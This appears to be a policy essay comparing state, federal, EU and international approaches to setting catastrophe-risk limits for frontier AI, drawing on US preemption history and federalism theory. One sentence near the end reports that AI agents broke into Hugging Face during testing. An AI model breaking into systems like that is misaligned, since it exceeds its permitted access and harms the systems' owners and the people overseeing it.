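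The announcement does not specify what likelihood of losing control would be acceptable, who would choose the independent experts, or what would happen to a developer that failed their checks. The AI Security Institute may answer some of these questions when it publishes details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. For now, Burnham is offering the institute's evaluations to companies and asking them to cooperate.

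The first standards are more likely to cover testing and incident reports than a maximum probability. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A limit of one in 10,000 per year would mean little if nobody could show a model met it. Common tests would still be useful, because governments that measured a capability the same way could compare their limits even if they set different ones.

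The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives it an advantage over the OECD. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both countries. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so either country could block the compact or sign it and do nothing. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes, the EU is also seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes that the American midterm elections have made agreement more likely.

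Britain intends to seek this agreement before passing its own dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure, by contrast, started in British practice and then spread to other countries.

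## How contests between levels of government have ended

The best-known American contests over who regulates a risky product ended with a federal statute that displaced some state laws and kept others. The table compares five of these contests with the unresolved one over frontier AI. It measures time from an early state law or bill on the subject, so the figures depend partly on which law or bill is chosen as the starting point.

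| Contest | Trigger | Who wanted one national rule | What states got in return | What survived | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety (1926) | Crashes and the first state flying laws | Aircraft makers and operators | Almost nothing | Lawsuits, through a later savings clause | 15 years |
| Vehicle safety (1966) | Road deaths and state rules on equipment such as seat belts | Safety advocates, then carmakers | Federal grants for road safety programs | Lawsuits, and standards for states' own vehicles | 5 years |
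| Car exhaust (1967) | California's smog controls and bills in other states | Carmakers | A waiver, for California only | California's standards | 7 years |
| Medical devices (1976) | Injuries, and California's own approval law | A House committee worried about interstate commerce | FDA review of risky devices, and a right to request exemptions | Claims that a maker broke federal rules | 6 years |
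| Industrial chemicals (2016) | A weak EPA and state bans on flame retardants | Chemical makers | Federal reviews with deadlines, and waivers | Older state restrictions, Proposition 65, lawsuits | 13 years |
| Frontier AI (unfinished) | California's SB 1047, then three state laws | AI companies and the White House | In the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers and federal emergency orders | In the FRONTIER Act, general state laws and most lawsuits | Nearly 3 years so far |

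The median for the five settled contests is seven years, so Congress is not unusually slow on frontier AI. But these contests are not a random sample, because they are famous largely for having produced a major statute or a Supreme Court case. Law journals rarely cover cases in which a state restricts a product, the maker complies and nobody seeks federal intervention. The table also leaves out contests that Congress never settled, such as the one over climate change.

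### How often Congress displaces state law

The U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations published the most thorough count of federal preemption laws, *Federal Statutory Preemption of State and Local Authority*, in 1992. The commission reviewed the federal statutes passed since 1789 and included a law if its text preempted state or local authority, if courts had ruled that it did, or if committee reports showed that Congress intended it to. It left out trivial cases.

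The commission's two principal investigators, one of whom was Zimmerman, found about 439 significant preemption statutes. Congress had passed 233 of them since 1969. Of the 113 that concerned health and safety, 87 dated from 1960 or later. The count includes statutes that let states set stricter standards as well as statutes that forbid it, so it does not show how often states lost that power. Zimmerman later put the total at more than 700 in *Innovative Congressional Minimum Standards Preemption Statutes*.

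*Preemptions in Federal Legislation in the 106th Congress* (Finlayson, Hall and Lex, 2001) gives a rough measure of how often attempts at preemption fail, which a count of statutes cannot show. Finlayson, Hall and Lex worked at the Congressional Budget Office, which reviews nearly every bill that a committee approves. In 1999 and 2000 they identified 80 bills with explicit preemption, of which 23 became law. The success rate of 29% is approximate because the office sometimes counted two versions of the same bill. It also covers only bills that a committee had approved, and most bills never get that far.

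### When companies turn to Congress

The standard explanation of why companies ask for federal rules comes from *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), by Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian. They argued that the first significant federal air pollution laws owed much to carmakers and the soft coal industry, which faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws and preferred a uniform federal one. DeShazo and Freeman call this "defensive preemption" in *Timing and form of federal regulation* (2007).

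Suppose the maker of the gas heater spends $10 million to design and test each version. If three states require three incompatible sensors, it spends $30 million. It would rather spend $20 million to meet one federal standard, even one stricter than any of the three state standards. But if the states only set different limits for the same sensor, the company can build to the strictest limit and sell that heater everywhere. It would then have less need for a federal standard, though it might still ask Congress for a weaker limit.

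In Senate testimony, Untereiner (2007) made the business case for preemption, that one federal rule is usually far better for companies than a mixture of federal, state and local ones. But the Center for Progressive Reform's *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change* argues that companies almost never complain about a patchwork unless the state rules are tougher than the federal one. The three state frontier AI laws share a template, so the industry's interest in preemption probably has more to do with what states might pass next than with differences among the current laws.

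Car exhaust, industrial chemicals and frontier AI fit the theory fairly well. Aviation fits less well, because the young industry wanted federal rules mainly to persuade the public that flying was safe. Carmakers resisted federal safety standards until a law looked unavoidable in 1966, then concentrated on making the standards uniform. OpenAI has also asked California for more regulation, which a company interested only in escaping state law would not do.

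DeShazo and Freeman added that state action can lead environmental groups, as well as industry, to seek federal legislation. State limits on greenhouse gases worried industry but did too little to satisfy environmental groups, so both wanted a federal law. DeShazo and Freeman called this convergence "the regulatory sweet spot" and expected Congress to pass climate legislation soon, probably with a cap on emissions and tradable permits.

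The House did pass such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Trachtman points out that Democrats failed even though they held the presidency and a supermajority in Congress. Demand from both sides was therefore not enough. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* argues that older industrial states supported federal air pollution standards because the standards also restrained less developed states that competed with them. Climate legislation would have left most states worse off for years, so it lacked a similar coalition.

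By that reasoning, a frontier AI law should be easier to pass, since few states have a large developer and the rest would bear little of the cost. But Karapin (2024) finds that party differences now outweigh state interests in Congress, and notes that Republicans opposed energy tax credits that would have helped their own states most. AI has not yet divided the parties as clearly as climate has, and the June draft and the FRONTIER Act each had sponsors from both parties.

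### Preemption without a federal standard

Congress has repeatedly refused to displace state safety rules without replacing them. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the attempt to add preemption to the 2025 defense bill and the SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 all failed. The 2016 chemicals reform, which limited state rules in exchange for a stronger EPA, passed.

Three failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Most preemption bills fail, including many that contain a federal standard. At the rate Finlayson and colleagues found, the chance that any three unrelated bills would all fail is:

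57 ÷ 80 = 71% for one bill

71% × 71% × 71% ≈ 36% for all three

The Senate's 99-to-1 vote against the moratorium is better evidence, because most failed bills never get a vote.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is a counterexample. For three years, it barred states and cities from introducing taxes on internet access and from taxing online sales in ways that discriminated against them. The federal government did not introduce a tax of its own. Congress attached the act to a large spending bill, let states that already taxed internet access continue, and set up a commission to study the subject. Congress then renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. The exception for states with older taxes ended in 2020.

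That history matters for proposals to freeze state AI laws temporarily because a three-year ban became permanent, and the states that had kept their taxes at the start eventually lost them. But the act was easier to pass than an AI moratorium because it cost states revenue and didn't remove anyone's protection from injury.

Airline deregulation also displaced state rules without replacing them. In 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services while phasing out federal control of them. The FAA kept its authority over safety. Buzbee (2012) sees preemption fights as typically a clash between long-term protection and an industry's dislike of regulation. Airline deregulation doesn't fit that description well, since most large airlines opposed it and passengers stood to gain from cheaper tickets.

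Sometimes Congress writes a substantive standard for one subject and preempts state law on another. The 1974 federal law on employee benefits regulated pensions in detail but at first said little about what health plans had to cover. It still displaced state laws that relate to either. *Body of Preemption* (2017) describes how the Supreme Court used the law to stop Vermont from collecting data on health insurance claims for its own health policy. A federal AI bill with strong disclosure rules could likewise block state rules on a danger that the bill barely addresses.

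Congress can also preempt state law through a provision in a bill it can hardly refuse to pass. The *Database of Congressional Preemption of State Laws and Regulations*, compiled for Representative Henry Waxman, grew out of a 2006 report that counted 57 House and Senate votes to preempt state law in five years. The database lists a December 2005 defense spending act that shielded makers of certain drugs and vaccines from state injury lawsuits. The FDA still regulated those products, so patients kept some protection.

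Congress has blocked state taxes, price controls and some lawsuits without setting a new federal rule, but none of these examples removed the only safety regulation of a dangerous product. A moratorium on state frontier AI laws would come close to doing that.

Adding federal requirements does not guarantee success either. The June 2026 draft offered twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies in return for its freeze on state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although one of its two sponsors was a Democrat. Roll Call reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also have written existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state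 laws for 3 years* (2026). Opponents evidently cared more about the strength of the federal standard than about the draft's other provisions.

### What states managed to keep

All five settlements in the table left states or injured people with some protection. Which protections survived seems to have depended heavily on who already had them. California's exhaust standards and the older state chemical restrictions predated the federal laws that preserved them, so states that expect preemption have a reason to legislate early.

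A surviving right to sue can still be worth little, as users of generic drugs and Roundup discovered when they sued over missing warnings.

In a survey from the late 1980s, the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations found that state officials favored federal minimum standards and permission for states to act where no federal standard was in effect. They agreed almost unanimously that every preemption statute should have an expiry date. The June draft had one, but the FRONTIER Act does not.

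A waiver lets a state write new rules as well as keep its old ones. Carlson (2008), in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, calls California a "super-regulator". Typically, California adopted a strict standard for cars, the federal government followed within a year or two, and California then tightened its rules again. Carlson counts at least nine rounds. Between the mid-1960s and 1990, the California standards cut emissions of several pollutants by more than 90%.

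In 1985, Elliott and his coauthors explained how state laws lead to federal ones. Carlson argues, in a longer article from 2009, that federal law also made the states more active, because it gave a few of them special authority and they built expert agencies to use it. Her second example is the Northeast, where the Clean Air Act had grouped states to deal with smog. They set a joint cap on nitrogen oxides and let polluters trade permits, and from 1999 to 2002 emissions stayed 11% to 20% below the cap. EPA then extended the program to eleven more states.

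Letting one state experiment limits the damage if its rule proves too costly, and lets other states see the results before they decide. The EU's chemicals law can work similarly without giving any country special status in advance, as it did after France restricted paper insulation.

The weakness of letting a state set its own standards with federal permission is that the federal government can refuse or withdraw that permission. In December 2007, EPA refused California's first request for a waiver to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. It granted the waiver in 2009, after a new president took office. Congress canceled three other waivers in 2025. Carlson suggested giving California the same role for household appliances, but Congress has not done so. The FRONTIER Act would not give any state such a role for AI.

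### Products that travel and pollution that stays

Congress has generally barred states from setting stricter rules than its own for products that companies sell nationwide, including rules on car design and pesticide labels. It has generally let states be stricter about pollution from a fixed place, including rules on factory air, drinking water and hazardous waste. A manufacturer saves money by making one product for the whole country, but a factory in Ohio gains little from having the same limits as one in Oregon.

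Federal law treats the construction of manufactured homes differently from their installation. States must keep their construction standards identical to the national ones because factories ship the homes across state lines. But workers install each home at a particular site, and Finlayson and colleagues report that a 2000 law made the federal installation standard a minimum.

States can sometimes restrict a nationally sold product more tightly than the federal government does. They may ban a pesticide that EPA has approved, and West Virginia may ban nearly all use of an abortion drug that the FDA allows. In 1963 the Supreme Court let California turn away Florida avocados that met the federal standard but contained less oil than California required. Congress had not clearly barred stricter state rules in any of these cases, and the courts did not infer such a bar simply because the product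 crossed state lines.

Frontier AI is a national product, so this pattern points toward a federal ceiling, as the House bill of July 2026 proposed. But the pattern describes products that mostly endanger the people who buy or use them. Cyberattacks and epidemics, like pollution, also harm other people, and they spread much farther. Proposals for a federal floor followed the November elections, so the choice between a floor and a ceiling is still open. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the new Congress to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but sees a chance of a federal standard.

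### How long a settlement lasts

Congress has sometimes reversed itself quickly. It passed national bankruptcy laws in 1800, 1841 and 1867 and repealed all three, the first two within three years, before passing a lasting one in 1898. But a state that loses authority to Congress cannot count on getting it back. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations found only 34 statutes before 1992 that gave states relief from an earlier preemption, about one for every 13 preemption statutes.

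Courts reopen settlements more often, because preemption clauses are usually short and vague. The Supreme Court heard ten preemption cases in its 1962 to 1964 terms, or 2% of its docket, and 39 in its 1985 to 1987 terms, or 9%. According to a Cato Institute article citing a count in the *Harvard Law Review*, the Court decided more than six such cases a term from 1983 to 2003 and ruled for preemption in about half of them. That rate can't be applied to an average state law, because the Court mostly chooses cases on which lower courts disagree.

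Important rulings can take decades. The airbag decision in *Geier* came 34 years after the vehicle safety law it interpreted. The catheter decision in *Riegel* came 32 years after the law at issue, and the Roundup decision came after 54. Until then, companies and states did not know exactly what Congress had settled. If the FRONTIER Act passed with its ambiguous ban on "new substantive obligations", California might wait a long time to learn whether it could cap the risk of a catastrophe.

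Aviation has been more stable. No state has regained control of aircraft design, and the disputes are about lawsuits. For air pollution from factories, the system of federal minimums and stricter state rules has also lasted since 1970, perhaps because a federal minimum gives states less to fight about.

Who sits on the Supreme Court matters more in preemption cases than it used to. In *Preemption in the Rehnquist and Roberts Courts*, Greve, Klick and colleagues (2016) classified the Court's preemption decisions from its 1986 to 2012 terms by subject, type of party and how the justices voted. They found that the justices had come to disagree much more often and increasingly voted in ideological blocs. They also cite Bradley Joondeph's study of 560 preemption cases in the federal appeals courts between 2005 and 2009. More than 94% of the published decisions were unanimous, but in the most contested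 ones, Republican appointees voted for preemption about 73% of the time and Democratic appointees about 21%.

The Roundup case did not follow those lines, since its two dissenters were appointees of presidents from different parties.

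## Which level suits which part of the decision

Past settlements between the states and Congress mostly reflect who had bargaining power at the time, so they are a poor guide to which level of government would decide best. Economists and legal scholars have worked on that problem since the 1950s. The considerations they use often conflict:

| Consideration | Favors a lower level when | Favors a higher level when |
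|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Victims live in the place that makes the decision | Harm crosses borders |
| Preferences | People in different places want different trade-offs | Nearly everyone wants the same protection |
| Knowledge | Officials need to know local conditions | Officials need rare experts or secret intelligence |
| Legitimacy | Local voters can remove whoever chose the limit | Outsiders who face the risk would otherwise have no vote |
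| Capture (undue industry influence over a regulator) | Industry dominates the national agency | One large employer dominates a state |
| Speed | The national legislature is deadlocked | An emergency needs one order that applies everywhere |
| Cost of one mistake | Damage stays local and others can learn from it | One lax government can endanger everyone |

### Oates's theorem and harm that crosses borders

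The economist Wallace Oates formalized the case for local decisions in 1972. His decentralization theorem holds that letting each state choose does at least as well as any single national rule if costs and benefits stay within each state, the national government has no cost advantage, and it must treat all states alike.

Suppose two states, one cautious and one frugal, each have a million users of the gas heater. A second sensor would save eight lives a year in each state and cost users there $70 million a year. People in the cautious state would pay $15 million to prevent a death, and people in the frugal state $5 million:

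Cautious state: 8 × $15 million − $70 million = +$50 million

Frugal state: 8 × $5 million − $70 million = −$30 million

If each state decides for itself, only the cautious one requires the sensor, and the total gain is $50 million. A national requirement would yield $20 million, because the frugal state's loss offsets part of the gain.

Now replace the heaters with a chemical plant in each state. A safety system costs the same and saves the same number of lives, but half of the people it saves live across the border:

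Cautious state acting alone: 4 × $15 million − $70 million = −$10 million

Frugal state acting alone: 4 × $5 million − $70 million = −$50 million

Neither state would require the system. A national requirement would still yield $20 million, because it would still save eight people in each state. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate with the same pattern, in which the better choice shifts from local to central control as more of the effect crosses borders. In the two-state example, the cautious state stops requiring the system once about 42% of the people it would save live elsewhere.

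The cautious state could also pay the frugal state to adopt the safety system. The system would save four of the cautious state's residents, a benefit the cautious state values at $60 million, so it could cover the frugal state's $50 million loss. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, calls cross-border harm a "compelling" reason for federal regulation where such bargains are unlikely. Air pollution is one such case, since each source affects a different group of states and nobody has settled how much pollution an upwind state may send. Bargaining over frontier AI would be harder still, because almost every government in the world would need to take part.

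California has about 39 million people. If a pandemic killed people evenly around the world, only about one victim in 200 would be Californian, and about 4.2% would be American. In the earlier benefit-risk example, a model with $200 billion in benefits failed once its chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people exceeded 1.5%. If the test counted only American deaths, the result would be very different:

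1,000,000 deaths × 4.2% × $13 million = $546 billion

$200 billion ÷ $546 billion ≈ 37%

A national government that ignored foreigners could therefore approve a model with a one-in-three chance of causing the pandemic.

Three states have passed laws to protect people from AI catastrophes and Congress has not, although by this logic we would expect states to do even less than Washington. One likely reason is that the costs of regulation cross borders too. Illinois can impose audits on companies mostly based in California, and few Illinois voters will pay for them, so a state may be too strict as well as too lax.

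Revesz presumes that states should decide unless there is good reason otherwise, because preferences, the benefits of protection and the cost of providing it all vary by region. The cost argument mostly doesn't apply to frontier AI, since a safeguard in a model costs the same wherever its users live. Preferences might still differ. Gulf Today's *AI needs rules and states can't be forced to wait* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a figure that nearly 97% of Americans want rules on AI safety and security, but that figure doesn't measure whether Texans and Californians would accept the same odds of a disaster.

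### Revesz on the race to the bottom

For years, supporters of federal environmental law also argued that states compete for factories by relaxing their standards, and that all end up with dirtier air than their residents want. Revesz attacked this "race to the bottom" argument in four steps.

He first treated a state as a seller of the right to locate there. Competition among sellers is usually good, so someone has to explain why it would be bad here. He then used a model by Oates and Robert Schwab, in which states compete through both taxes and environmental standards. Each state weighs cleaner air against higher wages, and the resulting standards are the best for society.

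Revesz conceded that real conditions can depart from the model of interstate competition. A very large company may extract a standard that is too lax, which calls for a federal floor. A state with something scarce to offer may impose one that is too strict, which calls for a federal ceiling. He also argued that a federal environmental standard would not end the competition, because states could still compete by cutting taxes or relaxing other rules.

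Revesz's critics Daniel Esty and Kirsten Engel replied that states behave strategically, unlike small sellers in a perfect market. Revesz answered that this shows competition between states can go wrong, but not whether it makes standards too lax or too strict. That is a good answer to a theoretical argument for floors everywhere, but it doesn't settle what happens in a particular industry.

The race to the bottom is probably weaker for frontier AI than it was for factories. New York's act covers models deployed in the state, so a developer would not escape it by moving its headquarters to Texas, though it might still move its testing. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) proposes that states often try to fit in with one another and adopt similar or identical rules. The three frontier AI laws share a template, which fits that account and weakens the claim that states are conducting separate experiments.

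Revesz found that federal law had sometimes made cross-border harm worse. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited pollution in the air around a plant, which gave states a reason to favor tall smokestacks that sent the pollution to neighboring states. The number of stacks higher than 500 feet in the country rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985. An AI limit that covered only released models could have a similar effect, because developers might keep their most dangerous models for internal use.

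### Buzbee's case for floors

Buzbee objects to federal ceilings because they keep anyone else from correcting a federal mistake. An agency may rely on old information, put off revising a rule, or give in to the industry it oversees. Under a floor, a state that notices the mistake can correct it within its borders, and its example may prompt the agency to reconsider. Lawsuits also involve people with different motives and ways of getting information from a company.

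Suppose each of three regulators has a 20% chance of overlooking a dangerous model, and any one of them can block it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

20% × 20% × 20% = 0.8%

But if each of the three regulators also has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe product, the chance that at least one does so is 27%. Extra regulators are therefore worth having when approving a dangerous product would do far more harm than losing a safe one. That is probably true of a model that could help cause a pandemic, and less so of software that schedules hospital appointments.

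The calculation's weak point is its assumption that regulators miss dangers independently of one another. Three regulators that read the same test results from the same developer would tend to miss the same dangers. A state adds much more protection if it can run its own tests or compel disclosure of documents that the national agency has not seen.

AI also makes Buzbee's worry about outdated rules more pressing. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) notes that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading reasoning model. If a federal ceiling had such a gap, states could not fill it.

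Floors do reduce uniformity. Revesz accepts ceilings for cars and pesticides, because separate versions for different states would lose the savings from mass production. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* warns of a "balkanized" market for AI. Gulf Today counters that the largest technology companies already adapt their products to legal systems around the world. Adapting a privacy setting or an age check is easier than adapting a safeguard that developers train into the model.

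### States and the national government

States have often acted while Congress waited. Tech Policy Press' *States Are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* credits them with the first standards for early household chemicals, buildings and the electrical grid. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Winter and Bullock would prefer one national set of rules, but they think it would be "incredibly foolish" to remove state transparency laws without a federal replacement.

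Early state action also postpones decisions that nobody can yet make well. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how towns first regulated electric power, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress took authority over interstate wholesale sales in 1935 but left retail sales to the states. In the 1880s, a power plant had to be within a few miles of its customers, so few people could have worked out that division of authority.

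However, states can learn from each other's experiments only if the results are visible. Suppose one state allows a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per year and another allows one in 10,000. Over ten years, the first would have a 99% chance of no catastrophe and the second a 99.9% chance. Other states could learn from these two which reporting deadline or audit rule works better, but almost nothing about which risk limit is right.

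The case for federal authority rests largely on capacity. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that AI may have very serious national security effects within ten years, and possibly within two, and that serious regulation may then be necessary. In Bullock's view, only the federal government has the expertise, money and constitutional position to carry it out, and Congress should start now because an agency cannot build that expertise in days or months.

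His example is Illinois, whose act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but gives no agency explicit power to define it. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by causing developers the least trouble. A federal department could write rules on conflicts of interest, license auditors and revoke the licenses of bad ones. Winter and Bullock add that the federal government holds intelligence about foreign governments' aims and has run a security clearance system for decades.

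This is a strong argument for federal testing and enforcement, but it does not justify taking away states' right to demand more safety. Bullock himself judged the June 2026 draft bill worse than no bill because it would have displaced all state regulation of AI development. He feared the country would be stuck with a 2026 framework while models became more dangerous.

The federal government also does not yet have all the capacity it would need. Winter and Bullock report that both the American and European governments struggle to hire AI experts, whom companies can pay many times as much. States may also build more capacity over time. The law professor Peter Swire observed that many states eventually developed large and sophisticated environmental agencies, which weakened the argument that only the federal government could do the work.

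### Brussels, an international body and the developers

The EU can influence companies that no European government could regulate alone. Developers want access to its roughly 450 million people and want to avoid fines based on their worldwide turnover. If maintaining a separate European version of a model is expensive, a developer may apply the European rule everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect.

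A developer can also choose not to release a model in Europe. Europeans would then lose the model's benefits and could still be victims of an attack planned with it in another country. The EU therefore has the most influence when complying with its rules costs developers less than the European market is worth to them. This is more likely for testing and disclosure rules than for a limit that would keep a company's best model off the market. The EU also has weak influence over how developers use models internally, as the dispute over the AI Office's authority to investigate testing incidents shows.

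Only an international limit would cover everyone at risk, including the 96% of people who live outside the United States. It could also stop developers from moving to the country with the loosest rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization set collision limits for shared airspace for the same reasons.

Countries that disagree about AI may not agree on an international risk limit, or may agree only on one so high that it changes nothing. The United States has already rejected centralized international control. Voters would also have less influence over an international committee than over their own legislature, and Campos and colleagues think regulators should choose the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes. An international body would be easier to defend if national parliaments approved the limit first.

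Some people would leave the decision to developers and make them pay for any harm. Developers know their models best and can change a safeguard overnight. If they had to pay the full cost of every accident, they would have good reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The money would also go to victims, whereas a fine goes to the government.

The difficulty is that a catastrophe can cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion releases the model from the benefit-risk example, with its 0.5% chance of a pandemic and its expected loss to society of $65 billion. The developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is much smaller:

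0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion

The developer would have no financial reason to buy a $10 billion safeguard that removed the risk, although society would gain $55 billion from it. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. Victims of a pandemic would also have to prove that the model had contributed to it, perhaps without access to the attacker's conversations. Liability works much better for frequent, smaller harms, such as bad medical advice.

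### Dividing the five tasks

No single level of government has to make the whole decision. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certificate for AI systems. An authority first publishes the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions under which it applies. Testers then calculate whether the system stays below that rate. They insist that the developer cannot choose the rate, because it is a judgment about what society will accept. The existing statistical tools they rely on measure random errors, such as a car's camera missing a pedestrian in glare, but not the danger from a determined attacker. Separating the two stages is still useful for frontier AI.

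Revesz makes a similar distinction. He sees little reason for every state to repeat the study of how dangerous a pollutant is, but more reason to let states choose their own standards once they have the results. For frontier AI, the five tasks might divide as follows:

| Task | Level best placed to do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the limit | Congress or the EU for now, with an international limit as the aim | Harm crosses state borders, and no international body yet has the authority |
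| Measure the risk | National institutes that share methods | Experts are scarce and some evidence is secret |
| Permit release | One national or EU authority | A developer needs a single, prompt answer |
| Enforce the rules | The national authority and the states | A second enforcer can act if the first does not |
| Compensate victims | Courts, with public money for disasters | Courts can examine individual injuries, but a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer |

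The first row is the most contestable because it prioritizes covering as many potential victims as possible. Someone who cares more about a state's right to refuse a danger would let states choose stricter limits, which someone who fears losing useful models would oppose.

Enforcement is the task that governments can most safely share. Two enforcers of one rule may duplicate work, but a developer still has only one limit to meet. The FRONTIER Act, for example, lets state attorneys general opt in to enforcing federal duties.

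### Three designs and how they fail

A design should still offer some protection when the government at the top does its job badly. The table compares three designs on that basis.

| Design | Top level sets a lax limit | Top level sets no limit | Top level stops enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National ceiling | States have to accept it | Nobody sets a limit, unless preemption waits for a federal standard | States can act only if Congress lets them enforce the federal rule |
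| National floor with state additions | Stricter states can go further | States can set their own limits | States can enforce their own laws, but other states may have none |
| International limit with national certification | Countries can go further if the treaty allows it | Each country decides alone | Other countries can refuse certificates, with little effect on cross-border harm |

A national ceiling gives developers one limit to meet and spares them conflicting state rules. It works well if the limit is right. If Congress allowed a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, a state that wanted one in 10,000 could only lobby Congress to change the limit.

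The danger is greater when federal law preempts state law first and the federal limit never arrives. Bullock would let Congress displace state laws only on subjects where it has adopted its own policy. He also suggests that preemption of narrow categories of law last only about two years, because AI changes quickly and ChatGPT was not yet public three years before he wrote. In *Preemption Hard Look Review, Regulatory Interaction, and the Quest for Stewardship*, Buzbee (2009) argues that when an agency claims the power to displace state law, courts should demand evidence that overlapping rules cause harm and check that the public had a chance to comment.

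Federal enforcement can also lapse for decades. The Cato Institute's *Why States, Not EPA, Should Set Pollution Standards* argued in the 1990s that EPA had repeatedly enforced air-quality requirements within states but had not enforced the rule against polluting downwind states in a quarter of a century. Cato favors state control, but its example weakens the case for either level, because the federal government neglected the task that upwind states had the least reason to do themselves.

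**A national floor with state additions** lets states set stricter limits than the federal one. Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* defends this design by citing the Clean Air Act, under which California and Connecticut have adopted stricter air standards than EPA's. This design gives up some uniformity for more protection. If the national limit is lax or missing, states can respond without waiting for Congress, and if federal officials stop enforcing it, state officials can still enforce their own laws.

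For catastrophic risk, a state's stricter limit protects its residents only if developers make the model safer everywhere. The same problem limits what states can do when federal enforcement stops. A state could also block a model whose benefits most Americans want. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring states to justify stricter limits with scientific evidence, as the 2016 chemicals law does for some waivers. But the agency reviewing the evidence might be the same one that chose the lax limit.

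**An international limit with national certification.** Countries would agree on a limit for total risk, and each would certify the developers in its territory, much as they certify aircraft. They would also have to divide the permitted risk among developers. If they accepted a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year from all models combined and gave ten developers equal shares, each developer's models could carry a risk of one in 100,000 per year. Countries would then have to reduce at least one of those shares to admit an eleventh developer.

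Negotiators who need everyone's consent may end up with whatever the most reluctant country will accept, so the treaty should let members set stricter limits. If they reach no agreement, national limits remain, which is better than having a national ceiling with no number attached. A country that certifies its own developers too generously is a harder problem. In 2019, other governments closed their airspace to the 737 MAX while the FAA still allowed it to fly. A country can likewise reject a model's certificate and keep its residents from using the model, but it cannot keep someone abroad from using the model to attack its hospitals. A treaty would therefore need inspections or penalties as well as the right to refuse certificates.

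### Whether a release can stay in one place

Much of the case for letting states set different limits depends on whether a developer can release a model in one state and keep it out of another. The clearest recent evidence is the federal action against Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, the administration prohibited Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the model, and Bullock writes that this was in practice an order to end public access.

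That order was an unusually hard test, because a company cannot tell a user's nationality from an internet connection. Location is easier to check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, and American betting companies already confirm that customers are in a state where online betting is legal. A developer could probably block a chatbot for most people in one state, although some would disguise their location.

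State rules may be good enough for harms to users themselves. If Utah bans a therapy chatbot that Nevada allows, few people in Utah will use it, and the two states can compare the results. This is close to Oates's model, in which each place chooses its own level of protection and bears most of the consequences.

Restricting access does much less against a cyberattack or a pandemic, because an attacker can use the model in Nevada to harm people in Utah. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run it), or thieves steal them, people can copy them across any border. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before there was any release to restrict.

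If one state sets a stricter catastrophe limit, the developer will therefore probably either withdraw the model from that state or make it safer everywhere. If the developer withdraws it, the state's residents lose the model's benefits but keep most of the risk. If the developer makes it safer everywhere, one state's voters have set the limit for the whole country. The developer's decision depends mainly on how much the state's market is worth, so a stricter limit is more likely to lead to a safer model if California sets it than if Wyoming does.
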